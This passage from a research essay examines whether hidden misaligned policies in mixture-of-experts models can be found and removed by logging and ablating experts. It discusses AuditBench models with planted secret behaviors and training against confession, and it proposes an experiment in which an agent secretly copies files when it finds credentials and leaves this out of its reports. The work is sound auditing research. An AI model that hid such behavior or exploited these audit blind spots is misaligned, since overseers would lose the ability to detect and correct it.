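With labels, the developer decides in advance which part of the model to remove, and doesn't have to search for the policy if it ends up there. Through absorption, that part can also capture related misbehavior that wasn't labeled, which could make that misbehavior easier to isolate and find. For example, a developer who could detect only crude misuse of credentials might also capture some subtler misuse that relied on the same computations.

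These methods would do little about a policy that resembled nothing the developer had labeled. The model would learn that policy in the parts the developer keeps, so removing the other part would leave it intact. The removal could even mislead developers if they treated it as proof that the model was safe. Ward and colleagues point out a similar danger with penalties. A developer who relied on the monitor could conclude that the penalized model never cheated, when it was deleting the rule check in a quarter of its attempts.

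Grouping experts by document, as EMO does, could make some policies easier to isolate without anyone knowing about them. It might also make them easier to find, because engineers could ablate a few dozen groups one at a time instead of thousands of experts. They would still need to test the model on the right kind of document, because the group responsible might rarely run on other kinds.

Wang and colleagues also propose watching for mismatches, such as a mathematics question that strongly activates experts for creative writing. This could expose a policy whose experts are unrelated to the task. It would probably miss an agent that misuses credentials while administering a server, because the task itself would activate the server experts.

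## How auditing and ablating experts could test for isolation

Engineers with a finished model's weights can apply all four tests of isolation, even if nobody trained the model with removable parts. They would test selectivity first, because logging takes little compute and the other three tests need a list of suspect experts.

### Drawing up a list of suspects

Engineers would first run the model on text that is as varied as possible. For each token and layer, they would log the selected experts, their gate weights and the lengths of their output vectors. The lengths matter because a selected expert's output may be close to zero, as Herbst and colleagues point out.

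Chen and Yao (2026), in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, logged which experts ran in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on half a million tokens each of Wikipedia text and code. The model has 256 experts in each of its 40 layers, and no layer had more than one that never ran. On average, a layer's 64 busiest experts for Wikipedia text and its 64 busiest for code overlapped by only 16%, compared with 25% for two random sets. A log of Wikipedia text alone would therefore make many coding experts look suspiciously idle.

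Half a million tokens is also too few to rank the rarest experts. An expert that runs for 1 token in 100,000 would run five times on average, but could run anywhere from one to nine times by chance.

The next step is to compare matched contexts, which also addresses selectivity. For the coding agent, one prompt might contain working credentials and the other a random string of the same length and format. The log should cover the agent's responses as well as the prompts, because routing can be the same for both prompts until the model begins to answer.

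With 6,144 experts, a 5% significance threshold would flag about 307 by chance. Chen and Yao measured chance differences by resampling expert selections within one kind of text. The difference between Wikipedia text and code was about 8,000 times as large as these chance differences. Resampling single tokens probably understates chance differences, because neighboring tokens often use the same experts. Auditors would do better to resample whole transcripts and retest any flagged experts on new pairs of prompts.

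Comparing each expert's weights before and after safety training could shorten the list further. This comparison bears on the fourth premise, that safety training leaves the policy in place, but doesn't directly address any of the four tests. An expert may be unchanged only because it seldom ran and so got few updates, as He and colleagues point out. A more informative comparison would look for experts that changed unusually little relative to others that ran about as often.

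Comparing experts to see which ones changed may not show which hold the policy, since an expert may change and still hold it, or be harmless without having changed. The comparison would also miss changes in routing, which the experiments with *RASA* suggest can account for much of an improvement in safety.

The comparison should also start from the base model, because almost every expert might look unchanged if engineers compared only later checkpoints. Zhou and colleagues ranked neurons by importance at successive stages of training in OLMoE and in Instella, another fully open MoE model. Between the base model and the first round of fine-tuning on example answers, the correlation between rankings was 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in Instella. Between later stages, it was above 0.997.

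### Meeting the trigger context

Logs reveal little about a policy if they contain no trigger contexts. If a trigger context appears in a fraction p of prompts, the chance of seeing it at least once in n prompts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a context appears once in a million prompts, auditors would need about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They would need almost 16 million for the same chance of seeing it at least ten times, and ten examples are still very few for comparing experts. A test with 10,000 prompts would have a 1% chance of including the context.

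Auditors who guess the right topic need far fewer prompts. If the trigger appears in 1 of every 1,000 prompts about server administration, about 3,000 such prompts would give a 95% chance of seeing it. But auditors would have to think of testing server administration, and a policy might depend on something they would never think to vary.

Auditors could also log expert use and work back from the experts to the trigger. They could save and read every passage, including those from the model's everyday use, in which a usually unimportant expert has a large influence. In a service that handles 100 million prompts a day, a one-in-a-million context would come up about 100 times a day. If an expert ran only in that context, the saved passages would lead auditors to the trigger without their having to guess it. The method fails if the policy uses an expert that ordinary text also uses often.

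### Ablating suspects against placebo masks

Once auditors can reproduce the misbehavior, they can test whether it depends on the suspected experts by ablating them in trigger contexts. They should also record whether the agent still completes its legitimate task, because removing a generally important expert would stop the theft too.

A placebo mask is useful only if its experts run in the trigger context, because masking an expert that the router did not select changes nothing. A placebo chosen by average use could fail to affect the behavior simply because its experts were not running. Good placebos would come from the same layers as the suspected experts, run for the same tokens, and have similar gate weights and output vectors of similar length. If a suspected mask reduces the behavior more than each of 19 such placebos does, the chance of this happening by luck is 1 in 20. That is adequate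 if the suspect was chosen in advance, but not if it was picked for having the largest effect among 6,144 candidates.

Selective experts can fail this test. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) describes masking experts exclusive to one language and then giving the model mathematics problems. In early and late layers, masking a language's own experts clearly reduced accuracy in that language, while masking those of other languages had little effect. In the middle layers, masking a language's own experts made almost no difference, so the model did not need them for the task even though they were selective for the language.

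### Three ways to switch off an expert

Engineers can ablate an expert in an MoE layer in several ways. They can set the expert's output to zero and leave everything else alone. They can also renormalize, scaling up the remaining gate weights until they sum to one again. Or they can bar the expert from selection, so that the next-ranked expert takes its place.

The toy example shows how much this choice matters. The gate weights summed to one. Expert 2 had a weight of 0.73 and returned (1, −1), while expert 4 had a weight of 0.27 and returned (1, 1). Suppose expert 1, which ranked third, would return (0, 1). Ablating expert 2 then gives three different results.

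| Method | Gate weights | Layer output |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | Expert 2: 0.73, expert 4: 0.27 | (1.00, −0.46) |
| Zero the output | Expert 4: 0.27 | (0.27, 0.27) |
| Renormalize | Expert 4: 1.00 | (1.00, 1.00) |
| Let the next expert in | Expert 4: 0.62, expert 1: 0.38 | (0.62, 1.00) |

Renormalizing makes expert 4 almost four times as influential, so any change in behavior could come from expert 4's larger role rather than from expert 2's absence. The effect is smaller with eight active experts, but removing one with a gate weight of 0.23 would still raise the other weights by 30%.

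Chen and Yao measured this effect in Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which normally runs ten experts per token. When they kept only the top five and renormalized their weights, accuracy on MMLU exam questions fell by 2.10 percentage points. When the five experts kept their original weights, accuracy fell by 0.55 points, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. About three quarters of the apparent damage therefore came from overweighting the remaining experts.

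A different drawback of zeroing is that it makes the layer's total output smaller or larger than usual, so later layers may receive a hidden state unlike any in training. This general disruption could eliminate misbehavior that depends on precise computations. Zeroing also isn't always the least disruptive option. Cutting Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from eight experts to four lowered performance by 4.65 points with renormalization, but by only 0.35 points with the best setting, which made the remaining weights smaller than their original values.

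Replacing the suspected expert with the router's next choice comes closest to what would happen if developers deleted that expert and released the model. But the replacement might also be able to carry out the misaligned policy, which would make the suspected expert look unnecessary, or it might disrupt the behavior for unrelated reasons. A result would be more convincing if all three methods agreed.

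Engineers also have to choose whether to mask suspects one layer at a time or in every layer at once. The router-only experiment on OLMoE used both methods. Single-layer masks show where an effect is located, but a backup in another layer can hide the effect. Masking suspects in all layers at once can overcome such backups. However, masks in early layers change the hidden states that reach later routers, so those routers might not have selected some of the later suspects even without a mask. The combined mask would then provide no evidence about those suspects.

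### Searching for backups and paths

Backups make an exhaustive search much harder because experts must also be ablated in combination. A model with 48 layers of 128 experts, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 6,144 experts but about 18.9 million pairs. At ten seconds per test, ablating each expert alone would take 17 hours, and ablating each pair would take about six years. The same model has 38.6 billion groups of three. Kimi K3 has 82,432 routed experts and about 3.4 billion pairs.

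If auditors know the token at which the agent begins to misbehave, they can start with the experts that ran for it. Eight experts run in each of 48 layers, or 384 in all, and ablating each of their 73,536 pairs would take about eight and a half days. This search would miss policies that depend on what experts did at earlier tokens, and backups that run only after an ablation has changed the routing.

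Auditors could also use random masks as a shortcut. If each mask removes a random 10% of the experts, it has a 1% chance of including both members of a given pair, so about 300 masks would have a 95% chance of removing both together at least once. Auditors could then look for experts that appear in every mask that stopped the behavior. But removing 614 experts at once might stop the behavior by damaging the whole model, so this method needs especially careful placebos.

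A policy that depends on a path of experts across layers is even harder to find by blind search. Choosing one expert in each of 16 layers with 128 experts gives about 5 × 10³³ possible paths. Auditors would have to build candidate paths from examples of the behavior, for instance by taking the expert that contributes most in each layer. Athmaram and colleagues found that forcing a full path through the middle layers had 17 to 28 times the effect of forcing a random path, compared with 2 to 4 times when they forced only the experts shared by the Chinese and English words for a concept. An audit that tested each expert separately could therefore miss most of a path's effect.

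### Checking that general ability survives

A narrow set of checks can mislead auditors in the exclusivity test. When Su and colleagues removed the three most disruptive experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, accuracy fell only from 79.5% to 76.1% on an easy science test, but from 89.6% to 42.4% on school mathematics. Auditors who used only the science test would have concluded that these experts did little else.

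The three experts were the same before and after the model's later training, so auditors could identify such experts in advance by their extreme outputs and be suspicious of any result suggesting that they are necessary.

Averages can also hide damage to a small share of tokens. When Engmann and colleagues removed seven of the eight active experts from OLMoE's last layer, the prediction for the median token barely changed, but for the worst-affected 5% of tokens, the probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 14 or more. An expert with a rare but important legitimate use could therefore look dispensable on average.

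The choice of text can decide which components look important. Zhou and colleagues removed half the neurons in the expert layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, keeping those that mattered most for a given collection of text. The reduced model solved 4% of the problems in a programming benchmark when the collection covered 11 kinds of text, and 67% when it covered only the five kinds that involve generating answers. A test of whether an expert serves only the misaligned policy could similarly miss the expert's other functions if it used the wrong text.

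Asking the original and ablated models the same questions makes smaller differences between them detectable. Chen and Yao calculate that 2,000 shared questions can reveal a difference as small as about 1 percentage point. If the models answer different questions, the smallest detectable difference is about 3 points.

### Forcing suspects on, and patching instead

To test sufficiency, engineers would add a bonus to a suspected expert's router score in ordinary contexts and see whether the misbehavior appears. Athmaram and colleagues used this method on concepts and formats. The results are easy to misread because the bonus also increases the expert's gate weight. With a bonus of 6, the chosen experts already ranked first in every affected layer, but raising the bonus to 8 still increased the probability of clock-time tokens from 0.14 to 0.46.

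They therefore compared the religion experts with random experts that had similar rates of use or similar output lengths. Forcing the religion experts made religious words 3.7 times as likely as forcing experts with similar rates of use, and 6.6 times as likely as forcing experts with similar output lengths. A sufficiency test for a hidden policy would need the same controls.

A forced expert also receives hidden states that it would not normally process, so its output may mean little. When Athmaram and colleagues forced the path for words about nature, religious words became more likely and words about nature less likely. If an agent behaved strangely after auditors forced a suspected expert on, the expert might hold a hidden policy, or it might be processing unfamiliar input. If the agent's behavior didn't change, the expert might still be able to switch on the policy when it receives its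 usual cue.

Activation patching avoids part of this problem by copying an expert's contribution from one run of the model into another. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) used it in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* to look for the experts that help recall individual facts. They gave a model prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and compared its scores for the right answer, Virginia, and a wrong one, Milan. Then they added random noise to each prompt's subject, which weakened the preference for the right answer, and tested which parts of the original run could restore that preference.

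For expert e, the patch is

patch = gₑEₑ(x) in the original run − gₑEₑ(x) in the noisy run

where a term is zero if the expert did not run. The researchers added this vector to the layer's output at the last token of the noisy run. They kept the routing fixed, with no renormalization and no replacement expert.

They used 128 facts to choose a layer and an expert in each model, and another 128 to test the choice. To avoid picking an expert that had helped with only a few facts, they considered only experts that ran for at least half of the first 128.

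| Restored component | Qwen3-30B-A3B (layer 44) | Mixtral (layer 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the whole expert layer | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Chosen expert alone | +0.46 | +0.10 |
| Chosen expert compared with other active experts | +0.40 | −0.18 |

Each number is the amount by which the patch increased the right answer's lead over the wrong one, except in the last row, which gives the chosen expert's advantage over other active experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, expert 69 alone produced 51% of the whole layer's effect. Patching in its contribution from a different fact did not help, so the effect depended on the fact. But the patch never made the right answer the model's top choice.

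In Mixtral, the chosen expert did worse than the layer's other active experts. The two experts that the router originally selected worked much better together, outperforming random pairs by 0.30. An audit that patched or masked one expert at a time could therefore locate part of the computation in Qwen3-30B-A3B but miss it in Mixtral. The two models differ in too many ways to tell what caused the difference in results.

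For the coding agent, auditors could copy a suspect expert's contribution from a transcript with credentials into a matched transcript without them. If the agent then misbehaved, that would be evidence that the contribution is sufficient to cause the misbehavior. The expert would also have computed it from the input it normally receives. Copying in the opposite direction would test whether the expert's usual contribution is necessary. In both cases, later layers would still receive an unusual combination of signals, and a patch at one token might be too brief to start a policy that takes many steps. Lu and colleagues tested only single-token answers.

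### What labels and neurons add

Automatic descriptions of experts can help auditors decide which experts to examine first. An expert labeled "server credentials" would be an obvious choice. But a label based on common text can miss an expert's rare uses, especially if experts combine unrelated roles, as Lasy and colleagues argue. Herbst and colleagues recommend treating labels as tentative, checking them with ablations and unfamiliar text, and never relying on interpretability alone to guarantee safety.

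Neuron-level profiling is more useful once auditors have a suspect expert that fails the exclusivity test. They could rank its neurons by importance in trigger and ordinary contexts, then ablate only those that matter mainly for the trigger. The policy would then be isolated in neurons rather than in whole experts. That result would be a reason to doubt that the boundaries between experts matter much, since auditors could do the same in a dense model.

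### How internal tools performed in AuditBench

Auditors also have to correctly guess the behavior from what their tools reveal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 56 models with planted behaviors, such as flattering the user or secretly favoring one country's interests. The models combined 14 behaviors with two ways of planting them (example conversations or documents describing the behavior) and two ways of training the model not to confess.

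An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with each model and, in most setups, use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. Across 16 runs for each model and tool, it included the right answer this often:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
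| Completing answers with a fixed opening, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's hidden states toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to the model's internals. Tools that used them, including sparse autoencoders, helped mainly when researchers had planted the behavior with documents and used the weaker training against confession. In that case, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by about 4 points.

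Sheshadri and colleagues built the 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B and also released versions based on Qwen3 14B. Both are dense rather than MoE models, and none of the tools logged routing or ablated experts, so the results do not show how well an audit of a model's experts would work. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow fine-tuning can leave clear traces, which may make their models easier to audit than ones whose behavior developed more diffusely.

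Two of the results are still relevant to expert audits. One planted behavior had a narrow trigger. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent rarely found this behavior by chatting, and none of the internal tools helped. When the agent made the model write users' messages, the model wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent identified the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models trained less strongly against confessing. Auditors could use the same technique to find candidate triggers before they examine any experts.

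Steering toward honesty often made models confess to misalignment they did not have, and the agent wasted time on false leads. Auditors who force experts to activate could easily have the same problem.

### An experiment that would decide the question

Researchers could test the isolation hypothesis more directly by using ordinary training to teach matched dense and MoE models the same rare behavior, without controlling where in the network it is learned. Each MoE model would need two dense counterparts trained on the same data, one with the same number of active parameters and one with the same total. Otherwise researchers could mistake an effect of size for an effect of architecture.

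As a harmless stand-in for theft, researchers could reward the coding agent during agent training for copying a marked file to another server when it finds working credentials, and for leaving this out of its progress report. Working credentials would appear in 1 task in 100 for some models and 1 in 10,000 for others. Training could change any weight and would use the usual load balancing. All the models would then go through the same safety training, without any working credentials to find. Researchers would compare models that had learned the behavior equally well, and would repeat each run several times because the location of the behavior could depend on chance.

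Two groups would then examine the models. The organizers, who know the trigger, would look for the smallest set of components that passes all four tests. For a fair comparison, they would divide the dense models' neurons into blocks the size of an expert, grouping neurons that tend to be active together. They would fix the criteria in advance so that researchers couldn't adjust them to fit the results. For example, masking 1% of the experts or blocks might have to remove 90% of the behavior, while placebo masks remove less than 10% and general ability falls by less than 1 point. These thresholds are arbitrary.

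The auditors would not know the trigger, the behavior or which models had it. Suppose a team received eight models, four of them with the behavior. There are 70 ways to choose four models from eight, so a guess would have only a 1.4% chance of sorting them all correctly. Comparing teams that had routing logs and masks with teams that had only chat access would show how much the expert-level tools helped.

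If small sets of experts passed the organizers' tests in most MoE models, but equally small blocks in the dense models did not, sparse routing would probably be the reason. If much of the behavior depended on attention in both kinds of model, the fifth premise would be false for this kind of training. Whether the auditors found the policy would be a separate question, because they could miss even a perfectly isolated one if they never found its trigger.
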